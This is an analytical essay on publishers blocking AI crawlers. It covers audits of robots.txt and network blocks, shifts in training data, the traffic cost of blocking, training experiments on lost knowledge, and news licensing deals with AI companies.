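Blocks on OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, stopped rising in the spring of 2024. After that, outlets mostly added other AI crawlers to their block lists, and by 2025 the average reputable site listed 15.5 of them. OpenAI has therefore faced roughly the same level of blocking since 2024, while Anthropic lost access to a large part of the reputable press within a year.

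The table also shows outlets starting to refuse retrieval as well as training. In January 2024, GPTBot's refusal rate was 20 points above that of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request. By May 2025 the difference was 7 points. Zhu describes a similar sequence. After OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023, publishers had an obvious training crawler to refuse, and a gap of about 18 points opened between training and search refusals. In July 2024 Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool that refuses AI crawlers as a class, and search refusals began to catch up.

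Zhu also found a wider gap between training and search refusals at high-factual outlets (18 points) than at low-factual ones (4 points). Zhu interprets this to mean that better publishers distinguish between a company that takes their text and one that may send readers back. But if only 8% of low-factual outlets refuse anything, their gap can't be much wider than 8 points, which weakens that interpretation. As a share of the outlets that refuse anything, the gap is no wider at high-factual outlets (18 out of 47, or about 38%) than at low-factual ones (4 out of 8, or 50%).

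### Political leaning, and what the ratings can bear

Using Media Bias/Fact Check's political labels, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that 58.0% of neutral outlets barred GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

The large gap between left and right in those numbers disappears on a scale based on who shares each site. Robertson and colleagues built this scale by matching half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scoring websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 15,200 of these websites, not all of them news outlets. GPTBot was barred by 18.5% of the sites with a politically mixed audience, 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic one and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before the fight over AI training began, mixed and partisan sites barred CCBot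 at almost the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%. The finding that partisan sites stay open therefore holds on both scales, but the finding that right-wing sites are especially open depends on one organisation's labels.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that such labels involve human judgement and that the service concentrates on English-language outlets. Each rating also covers a whole outlet, so a tabloid's careful court report gets the same score as its celebrity gossip. Political leaning may also be correlated with accuracy, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the two separately, so their results don't show whether an accurate right-leaning paper refuses GPTBot as often as an accurate neutral one.

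### Refusals that robots.txt does not record

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is different for network blocks. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under a neutral name, then again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Requests under the name ClaudeBot were refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. Under the older name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Almost none of the misinformation sites that refused both crawlers had disallowed them in robots.txt.

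About 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites refuse ClaudeBot in robots.txt. When network blocks are also counted, the reputable figure stays at roughly 40% or more, but the misinformation figure rises to between 26% and 29%. Reliable outlets are still harder to collect, but by a much smaller margin than the headline audits suggest, which weakens the pessimistic argument. The test used simple requests from one location and only two crawler names, so the margin could be different for OpenAI or Common Crawl.

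Robots.txt has other gaps as a measure of which outlets are closed. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4, while robots.txt restricted only about 5%. Tobitt reports that Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising industry's technical standards body, IAB Tech Lab, told a London conference that many robots.txt files contain typos or faulty settings. A newspaper counted as closed in an audit may still admit a company that pays. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and let in only approved ones.

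All these audits also weight each outlet equally. A news agency whose reports run in hundreds of papers counts the same as a monthly magazine, so 55% of outlets could account for much more or much less than 55% of the reporting.

### Changes in a training dataset

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb releases from 2020 and 2025, each larger than 170 billion tokens, to see whether training data has shifted away from accurate outlets. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, a drop of about two fifths. Nearly half of reputable sites barred CCBot by 2025, so opt-outs could produce a drop of that size if the outlets that blocked it were typical in article length and output.

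Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that opt-outs caused the fall, and comparing only two end points can't establish that they did. More than half of those five years passed before publishers began refusing AI crawlers in 2023. In that time Common Crawl may have changed which pages it fetched, or the rest of the web may have grown faster than these outlets. Plotting the share for every release would show whether the fall began in 2023.

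Highly rated outlets also supplied fewer than one token in 200 even in 2020, so their withdrawal barely changes the average page in the dataset. The loss matters if those tokens held facts found nowhere else in the dataset, and finding that out requires a training experiment.

The paper's figures for hyperpartisan text are harder to use because they conflict. The body of the paper compares 2020 with 2025. By Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, hyperpartisan text grew by 28.8% on the right and 18.6% on the left over that period, and by the audience scores it grew by 12.1% overall. The discussion section compares the periods before and after 2023 and gives much larger increases of 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, so the left now grows faster. Different dates and scales may account for some of this, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not reconcile the figures. The share of hyperpartisan text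 probably rose, but it is unclear by how much.

FineWeb's educational quality has risen slightly, which is evidence to the contrary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 10,000 snippets from every release since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5, using the model that FineWeb's makers use to select FineWeb-Edu. The share of text scoring at least 3, the minimum for inclusion in that dataset, rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But a report on a council vote would probably score badly however accurate it was, so the news in FineWeb could get worse without changing the score.

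### What refusing costs a publisher

Publishers who block AI crawlers tend to say that AI companies give them little or nothing in return for their work. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, the Telegraph's SEO director, told BuzzStream there was "almost no value exchange". Blocking could still be a mistake if it drove readers away.

In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) estimated how blocking AI crawlers affected traffic to 30 large newspaper websites, most of which began blocking at some point from mid-2023. They compared traffic changes at papers that had just started blocking with changes at papers that had not yet done so or never did. Their latest estimate is that blocking reduced traffic by about 7% within six weeks. The December 2025 version of the paper put the loss at 23% of all visits and 14% of human visits, so older accounts of the study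 greatly overstate its current estimate.

Even the 7% loss is uncertain. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one estimate was clearly different from zero. The estimate from Comscore, which tracks households and so leaves out bots, is compatible with anything from a 14% loss to a 2% gain. After about 20 weeks, the loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Berman also did not find a loss among smaller news sites, ranked 101st to 500th by traffic.

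They suggest that assistants mention a newspaper less often once it blocks their crawlers, so fewer people think of visiting it. Six weeks seems too short for this to happen through training, since blocking GPTBot doesn't change a model already in use. It could happen through retrieval, although assistants sent newspapers few readers at the time. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites work by Lin which found that news sites slipped in the traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler, but not after blocking its training crawler. If that is right, a publisher can refuse training with almost no loss of traffic, as long as it still allows search.

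Blocking AI crawlers has also become easier. Liu identified 14,638 sites that barred Google-Extended before the end of August 2026, and nearly two thirds of them used a ready-made robots.txt file from Cloudflare, which site owners can turn on with one click to bar a list of AI crawlers. Nearly all the large sites wrote their own rules. Refusals made through the ready-made file are harder to interpret, because the site owner may not have thought about Google-Extended. The one-click option also makes lack of technical skill a weaker explanation for why misinformation sites stay open to AI crawlers.

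### Almost nobody left AI Overviews

Until 2026, a site could stay out of Google's AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. On 31 August 2026, Google made its opt-out switch for AI Overviews available to all websites worldwide, and it says that using the switch does not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search.

Only a site's owner can see whether the switch is on, so Liu looked for sites that kept their place in Google's results but were no longer cited in the overviews. One data provider stores each site's 50 most recent citations. A week after the switch became available, at least 99.5% of sites were still picking up new citations, whether they barred Google-Extended, only other AI crawlers, or none. Liu then examined results pages for 129,000 search terms and found no rise in uncited sites by mid-November.

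Of the 423 large AI-blocking sites that Liu could follow individually, only Reuters dropped out of Overviews completely. Overviews cited it on half of the results pages where it ranked in September, but on none of 108 such pages in November. Reuters has not said whether it used Google's opt-out switch. In June, its digital general manager, Phil Andraos, had told Digiday that "there's not enough data" on clicks to decide quickly (*Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*).

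Many publishers stayed, although in two randomised experiments cited by Liu, AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. A newspaper that leaves alone doesn't get those clicks back, because the overview still appears, built from other sources, and the newspaper loses its link. Publishers might gain if they all left together, but each one loses by going first. Katsur has urged them to take a similar step by blocking AI bots collectively, if only for 72 hours. Digiday notes that publishers that depend on advertising have the least room to experiment, because a fall in Google traffic directly reduces their income.

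Peyronnet predicted that the best publishers would be the first to leave AI search. Many of them have opted out of AI training, where they lose little by leaving, but hardly any publishers, good or bad, left AI Overviews in the first eleven weeks of Google's opt-out switch. The switch covers a whole domain, subdomain or directory, but Google must offer control over individual pages by March 2027, which could lead more publishers to use it. A newspaper could then keep its routine coverage in AI Overviews and withhold its exclusives, which an AI answer is least likely to find elsewhere.

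## Whether removing their text changes what a trained model knows

Researchers can test directly whether opt-outs reduce a model's knowledge by training two models that are identical except that one model's training data excludes the opted-out text. Fan and colleagues call the difference in performance between two such models the data compliance gap. In their experiment, the gap was about zero for general knowledge, but the experiment was too small to measure the gap for facts that only one publisher reported.

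### Three models from one dataset

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu and deleted every document from sites that, as of January 2025, used robots.txt to bar all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens. To simulate the whole news industry opting out, they made another version that also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version, using the same amount of training, 100 billion tokens, for every model.

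| Test | Score from guessing | All text | Opted-out sites removed | News publishers also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | Varies | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
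| Questions from New York Times articles | 25 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The three models' average scores are nearly equal. The model trained without opted-out text leads slightly only because of Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word like "it" refers to in a sentence. On the other nine general tests, the model trained on all the text is ahead by 0.3 points. News articles are unlikely to help much with Winogrande, so the five-point difference on that test suggests how much these scores vary by chance.

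Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a collection of factual claims of several types. Removing the news publishers' text did not lower scores on claims about facts that had changed over time or on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, although newspapers ought to help with both.

### Where the filtered models did worse

The model trained without opted-out text was worse at two other types of claim in Pinocchio: false claims that people wrote to fool language models, and facts from tables, lists and databases. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist falsified claims, and that tables are common on the scientific and medical sites that tend to opt out.

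They found a loss in medical knowledge by adding text back instead of removing it. They took a model trained on permitted text and restored the opted-out medical sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, for the last stretch of training. With 1.7 trillion training tokens in total, this raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. With only 100 billion tokens, the score on health and science claims rose slightly, from 41.5 to 42.1, but the research score fell from 57.4 to 57.0.

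Restoring ten large news sites, including the BBC, the Guardian and the New York Times, to the training data did not help the model answer questions drawn from Reuters articles. The comparison with medicine is uneven, though, because the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion.

The New York Times questions come closest to testing what a single publisher contributes. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Times articles. The model trained without the opted-out sites answered 27.5% correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with them, a difference of 14 questions. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and detecting it reliably would take about 16,000 questions if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Another model, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text, scored 30.2%, higher than the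 model trained on the Times but on far less text overall.

### How Times text survived the filter

To see how much opted-out text remained through republication, Fan and colleagues counted the documents that share a run of 50 consecutive words or word fragments with pages from three opted-out sites:

| Site where the text appeared | Matching documents, all text | Matching documents, opted-out sites removed | Fall |
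|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

Some of the surviving Times text was on Unilad, a British entertainment site, which had quoted a billionaire's essay on conservation. A small personal site had reposted a Times report on a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up. Medical Xpress lost the least because much of its material comes from elsewhere. One of its matches was an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which the newspaper Hamodia had also carried.

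The same mechanism seems to apply to books. Microsoft's developers deliberately did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found signs that the model had memorised quotations from them, probably because other websites had quoted the books.

These percentages count documents that contain some Times text, not how many Times articles survive. A thousand blogs quoting one famous essay would raise the count without preserving anything else the paper printed. A search for identical wording also misses rival reports that give the same facts in their own words, so the percentages could understate how much a model can still learn.

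### What this experiment could have missed

Several of the scores are barely better than guessing. If a model scores 20.8% on a test with five options, where guessing gets 20%, removing text can hardly lower its score. Small models also score near chance on the Times questions, but GPT-4o scored 89.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.7% without seeing the articles. Large models may have learned the answers from the Times or from copies of its articles, or they may be good at spotting implausible options, especially DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the options. Either way, we can't tell much from the small models' scores about how much a large model would lose if a developer removed the text.

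The general tests also contain few questions that depend on any one newspaper, and the "all text" training data didn't include all the news. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly rated news outlets supplied less than half a percent of the tokens even in its parent dataset, FineWeb. Articles that a newspaper published after refusing CCBot are missing from all three versions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of deleting old copies, and can't show what models lose when new reporting never enters the archive.

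More sites have opted out since January 2025, but this matters less for news than it might seem. Fan and colleagues counted a site as closed if it blocked any of the listed crawlers, so a newspaper that blocked one then and has blocked more since was already excluded. Their news-free version also left out many sites that hadn't opted out. It still didn't remove the whole news industry, since Zhu's audit alone covers 9,611 news and media publishers. Many of the small outlets that Fan and colleagues think make up for the large ones would have remained.

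### Larger models and models trained on permitted text

The closest thing to a larger-scale replication is a Norwegian study, which got a different result. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without publishers' books and newspapers. The model trained on them scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks. The researchers also gave the model without publishers' text extra training on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its average by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%.

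The tasks included translation, grammar and judging whether a review was positive, so much of the gain could be from better Norwegian rather than more facts. Publishers' text also made up a much larger share of the data than in the English experiment. Their books and newspapers came to 26 billion words, compared with 40 billion in the dataset without them, whereas opted-out sites held only 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens. When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mainly on English, adding publishers' text made very little difference, and the version without it ranked first for world knowledge. They suggest that extra text makes less difference to a model already trained on a lot of text, or that Mistral's training data already included similar material.

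After seeing the project's results, some rights-holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, so the team removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed on a par with the old ones. In Norwegian, as in English, removing a small part of a corpus seems to have little effect on average scores, while removing a large part has more.

Other developers have tried to avoid unlicensed text altogether. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected only public-domain text and text licensed for anyone to reuse. This is far stricter than honouring opt-outs and excludes nearly all newspapers. Their 7-billion-parameter Comma models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing. So a developer can build a useful model with almost no newspaper journalism,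 though not one that matches the latest models. Comma's sources include wikis, court opinions and the record of the British parliament, which cover many national events but are unlikely to mention small local ones, such as a town's vote to close its swimming pool.

Comparing models trained on permissively licensed text with ordinary ones can't isolate the effect of missing publishers, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained models of the same sizes on several datasets. Those trained on Comma's dataset or on Common Corpus, another permissive collection, scored below those trained on any of the curated datasets with mixed or unspecified licences. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which adds machine-written text to permissively licensed sources, nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on average. But it narrowed the gap almost entirely on two tests that reward text resembling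 instructions, and FineWeb-Edu led 64 to 59 on the other nine. Filtering by licence also often leaves less text. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), it lowered a model's accuracy by 1.2 points on a task of weighing evidence, but it also cut the training articles from 2,657 to 1,431.

The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) applied publishers' opt-outs to a model meant for general use. It removed text from sites that bar AI crawlers, including text collected before they did so, and lost more text in English than in other languages. The project's leaders, Antoine Bosselut, Imanol Schlag and Martin Jaggi, also worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment. But measuring the data compliance gap, the difference in performance from honoring opt-outs, would require comparing Apertus with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered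 text.

### How many documents it takes to learn a fact

Research on how often a model has to see a fact gives better evidence about single-source reporting. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough, and in a sample they checked by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Still, the number of relevant documents was strongly related to accuracy. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

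People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. To test for cause and effect, the researchers chose questions across the full range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from the training data and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had seldom answered those correctly anyway.

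That last result complicates the claim that opt-outs threaten rare facts most. If the only paper that reported the pool vote opts out, a weak model's knowledge barely changes, because it would not have learned the fact from one article.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) is closely comparable to the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment because its models also trained on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers searched the dataset for documents that answer each question and used a language model to discard accidental matches. Models with around 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions answered in over 50 documents as on those answered in one to five. On questions for which the search found no answer, one of these models was right only 0.8% to 1.5% of the time, depending on the question set. Models with 561 million parameters answered almost no questions correctly, however often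 the answer appeared in the dataset.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested the effect of model size by inserting artificial tasks into training data at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The experiment used tasks rather than facts, but the result suggests that removing rare text would cause larger models to lose more knowledge than smaller ones.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They then fitted this curve to 16 of the models, with quality running from 0 to 1:

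quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and γ is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and is steepest at x = 0, where quality is 0.5.

The formula gives a rough idea of how losing text might affect quality. For a model and topic where the expression in brackets is 0, losing half the text on the topic lowers 0.46 log₁₀S by 0.14 and quality from 0.50 to 0.47. Losing nine tenths lowers the term by 0.46 and quality to 0.39. A model about twice as large would make up for the larger loss, because 1.48 log₁₀2.05 is also 0.46.

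So where many copies exist, a developer can lose most of them and compensate with a moderately bigger model. A national story, for example, might go from 200 copies to 90. This supports the optimistic view of opt-outs, but that view fails when no copies remain, as when the pool vote goes from one copy to none, because log₁₀S then falls without limit and no increase in model size can make up for it.

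This use of the formula is only an illustration, because S counts works on a topic rather than documents that state a particular fact, and Smith and colleagues observed existing models without varying the training text. The curve also explains only 60% of the variation in quality. But the weakness on rare subjects persists in very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32.

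Later training doesn't easily repair such gaps. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the person, place or organisation had appeared in the original training data. The models never learned the updates about some of the rare ones.

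### Evidence from commercial models

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models without training any of their own. They used Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that one person compiled for AI training. They took 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, hid a name in up to 100 short passages from each, and asked models to fill it in.

Books in Books3 might be better known than others, so simply comparing models' scores on the two groups would mislead. Books3 contains unusually many books from certain years, especially 2011 to 2014. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used a book's publication year to predict whether it was in Books3, then estimated how much that predicted difference affected the scores. This works only if publication year doesn't affect the scores in any other way. That assumption is debatable because people may have written more online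 about books from some years than from others. However, the estimates changed little when Jia and Nagaraj accounted for readers' reviews and ratings.

A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for two GPT models and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These are relative gains on low scores. GPT-4o, for example, gained about 2 percentage points on an average accuracy of 11%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama showed no effect. The benefit was larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries for a model to learn from instead.

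Both patterns fit the research on frequency. They also suggest that a 1.5-billion-parameter model was unlikely to show losses, since an 8-billion-parameter model showed none after whole books were removed.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in hidden names measures memorisation, which has little to do with how well a model summarises, translates or reasons. He is right that the test is a limited measure of general performance, but a test of whether a model retains details from a particular source needs to be sensitive to that source. However, recognising a name in a passage is easier than answering a question about the book, so results for news facts could differ.

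### Opt-outs also remove the questions

Some tests are now less able to detect lost knowledge because their makers also respect opt-outs. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short questions with obscure answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified*, by removing duplicates, errors and ambiguous questions. They also removed questions whose reference pages came from publishers that use AI controls in robots.txt, which cut the set from 2,664 to 1,855. They explain that the answers to such niche questions may appear on very few websites.

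This is a reasonable courtesy to publishers, but it removes the questions that a model that respects opt-outs would be most likely to get wrong. If a developer stopped training on those publishers' pages, the model could lose the facts with no change in its score.

Removing the 809 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 54.4 to 55.0, so the model must have done nearly as well on them as on the rest. Other sites may have carried the answers, or Google may equally have collected the pages before the publishers opted out. The original SimpleQA still contains the deleted questions, so researchers could use them to test two large models, one trained with opted-out text and one without.

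Fan and colleagues withheld the data behind their Times questions for copyright reasons, and de la Rosa and colleagues did not release the models trained on publishers' text. Independent researchers therefore can't repeat either test exactly.

### An experiment that would settle it

Jia and Nagaraj say the ideal experiment for books would make a random selection available for training and withhold the rest, but that training commercial-scale models just for this would cost too much. A developer that is going to train a large model anyway could run the same experiment with news at little extra cost.

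The developer would license the archives of several newspapers, including small local ones, and pick one fact from each of many thousands of articles. Researchers would search the rest of the training data, as Gu and colleagues did, and count the other documents that state each fact. The developer would then withhold a random selection of the articles from training. Copies on other sites would stay in the training data, because a real opt-out doesn't remove them.

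After training, the researchers would ask the model for each fact without search or multiple-choice options, and let it answer "I don't know". They would compare the model's accuracy on included and withheld articles separately for facts with no other copy, a few copies and many copies. If republished copies preserve what models know, withholding an article should make no difference once a few copies exist. To detect a drop in accuracy from 10% to 8% in one of these groups, the researchers would need about 3,200 included and 3,200 withheld articles in that group.

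The answer also depends on how many facts appear in only one source. Suppose that 40% of the facts in local papers appear nowhere else, and that training on those articles raises a model's accuracy on these facts from 1% to 11%. Withholding the articles would lower the model's overall accuracy on local news facts by 4 percentage points. If only 5% of the facts appeared nowhere else, the loss would be half a point.

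Withholding scattered articles would still underestimate how much a model loses when a whole newspaper is removed from its training data. The model would train on the paper's other stories about the council, which might help it learn about the pool vote from a brief mention elsewhere. The developer would also need to withhold some entire outlets, and every outlet in some regions, since neighbouring papers often have the same owner. It should also repeat the test at several model sizes, because a loss too small to detect at 2 billion parameters could be substantial at a trillion.

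Outsiders can't run this experiment on a company's model, but developers already look for such gaps in their own models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes comparing a model's answers with and without search to tell whether its training text lacked a fact or the model had failed to learn it. As an easy first step, developers could sort the facts missing from the training text by whether their publishers had opted out.

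## What licensing deals cover and which publishers get them

A licensing deal can put opted-out articles back into a model's training data. But most news deals announced since mid-2024 cover showing articles in answers, and the sellers are mainly large English-language publishers.

### How many deals there are

The highest counts cover all the creative industries. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of deals between rightsholders and AI companies at about 280 in April 2026. Its footnote cites a blog post from February 2025, which is weak support for a 2026 figure. But a report for the British record industry's trade body found a similar number, 274 by early 2026, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*.

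Trackers that rely on public announcements and press reports list fewer deals. Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In June, news accounted for 48 of the 91 deals then on his list, according to his article in Media & the Machine, *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists only publishers' deals and had just over 40 in late November. For most of these, according to the tracker, at least one party has not confirmed the terms.

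Counting titles instead of contracts gives much bigger numbers. *Platforms and Publishers*, a tracker last updated in February 2025, lists 100 deals but 704 news brands. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works* mentions about 4,000 publishers that license articles for AI summaries in Factiva, Dow Jones's news database. It also mentions over 500 publications and other rightsholders that have deals with ProRata, a start-up that promises to share the revenue from its own answer engine. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata has not yet paid its publishers. Neither the Factiva nor the ProRata arrangement provides content to ChatGPT or Gemini.

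Nobody knows how many private contracts exist. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 for every public deal, which would mean at least 4,500 by June 2026. That ratio is a guess, but even a far lower one would mean that most deals are private.

### Who is buying

OpenAI has signed the most public deals, 24 of the 91 on Kelly's list, but its share has fallen. It accounted for 53% of the first 34 deals, according to Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, and 26% of the first 91.

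Meta signed deals with seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta has since added Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and the New Yorker. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced partnerships with publishers that bring "past and real-time reporting" into the answers of its assistant, Siri AI. Apple offered the partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

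Anthropic held out longest against paying publishers. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, until it paid the Associated Press (AP) in November 2026. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of an Adweek story, says the deal lets Claude show AP's results live on the night of the US midterm elections. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to force it to negotiate. A feed of election results is a small purchase compared with a newspaper's archive, and Anthropic may also have bought other content privately.

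### What the contracts allow

Most deal prices are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collected 73 public data deals, 26 of them for news, and found no price for 57 of the 73. The table below draws on the British trade publication Press Gazette, which tracks what each news deal covers, for every row but the last. The last row comes from LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*.

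| Deal | What the AI company gets | Training | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, July 2023 | Archive back to 1985 | Yes | Undisclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Articles from the Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Australian and others | Apparently: the deal covers use in OpenAI's language models | Over $250m for five years |
| Guardian and OpenAI, February 2025 | Short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT | Not mentioned | Undisclosed |
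| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | Yes | $20m to $25m a year |
| Reach and Amazon, March 2026 | Articles to support the Nova model and Alexa's answers | Probably | Depends on use; rate undisclosed |
| Folha, UOL and OpenAI, May 2026 | Live news feed, for summaries with links | Not mentioned | Undisclosed |

News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI is the largest reported for news, at about $50 million a year. As far as Jia and colleagues could tell from public statements, flat-fee contracts like this one pay nothing extra when the buyer retrains a model or earns more from it. The contract is confidential, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI may train new models on the articles after it expires.

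Publishers commonly license their articles to one AI developer while suing another, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The New York Times sold training rights to Amazon while suing OpenAI for training without permission. CNN sells content to Meta, News Corp sells to Meta and OpenAI, and both publishers are suing Perplexity.

Folha, one of Brazil's main newspapers, sued OpenAI in 2025 and asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that used its articles. Under the settlement, OpenAI receives a live feed from the newspaper. OpenAI called the deal its first media partnership in Brazil and said it involves summaries in ChatGPT.

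The best-known prices are not typical of what most publishers get. Kelly's early list averaged $24 million per publisher, but in 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. Future, a British magazine group, said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

### From training to display

Kelly counted 2 deals with live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026, out of a projected 36 deals that year. Training has become less prominent over the same period. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included it, and by September 2026 it was the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because a contract can include training without emphasising it. Kelly's list also covers music, images and video.

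The change is clearer in OpenAI's news deals. Up to 22 May 2024, Press Gazette's tracker lists content deals with seven news publishers: AP, Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa, the Financial Times, Dotdash Meredith and News Corp. It mentions training or use in OpenAI's models for all seven, though it lists training as only likely for the Financial Times. From 29 May 2024 to April 2025, it lists ten more deals, beginning with The Atlantic and Vox Media and ending with the Washington Post, and mentions training for none of them.

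A contract may allow training even if its announcement doesn't mention it. If Kelly is right about 2024, some of these ten contracts probably do. Le Monde is a firmer example because it stated the terms of both deals. It let OpenAI train on its articles in March 2024 and withheld that right from Perplexity in May 2025. But Perplexity mainly sells search, so it may not have wanted training rights.

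AI companies still sign training deals with publishers. Examples include Amazon's contracts and Meta's deal with News Corp, which is worth up to $50 million a year and covers archive articles as well as new ones. John Monterubio, a licensing lawyer quoted in Loeb & Loeb (2025), still sees a market for training deals but expects more deals designed to bring readers to publishers' sites.

One reason for the change may be that developers don't want to pay for training text they can collect anyway. When the British parenting forum Mumsnet offered OpenAI a licence for its six billion words, OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets that are not easily accessible online, according to Mumsnet's founder. But no existing model has trained on this morning's news, so an assistant needs access to a current source to answer questions about it.

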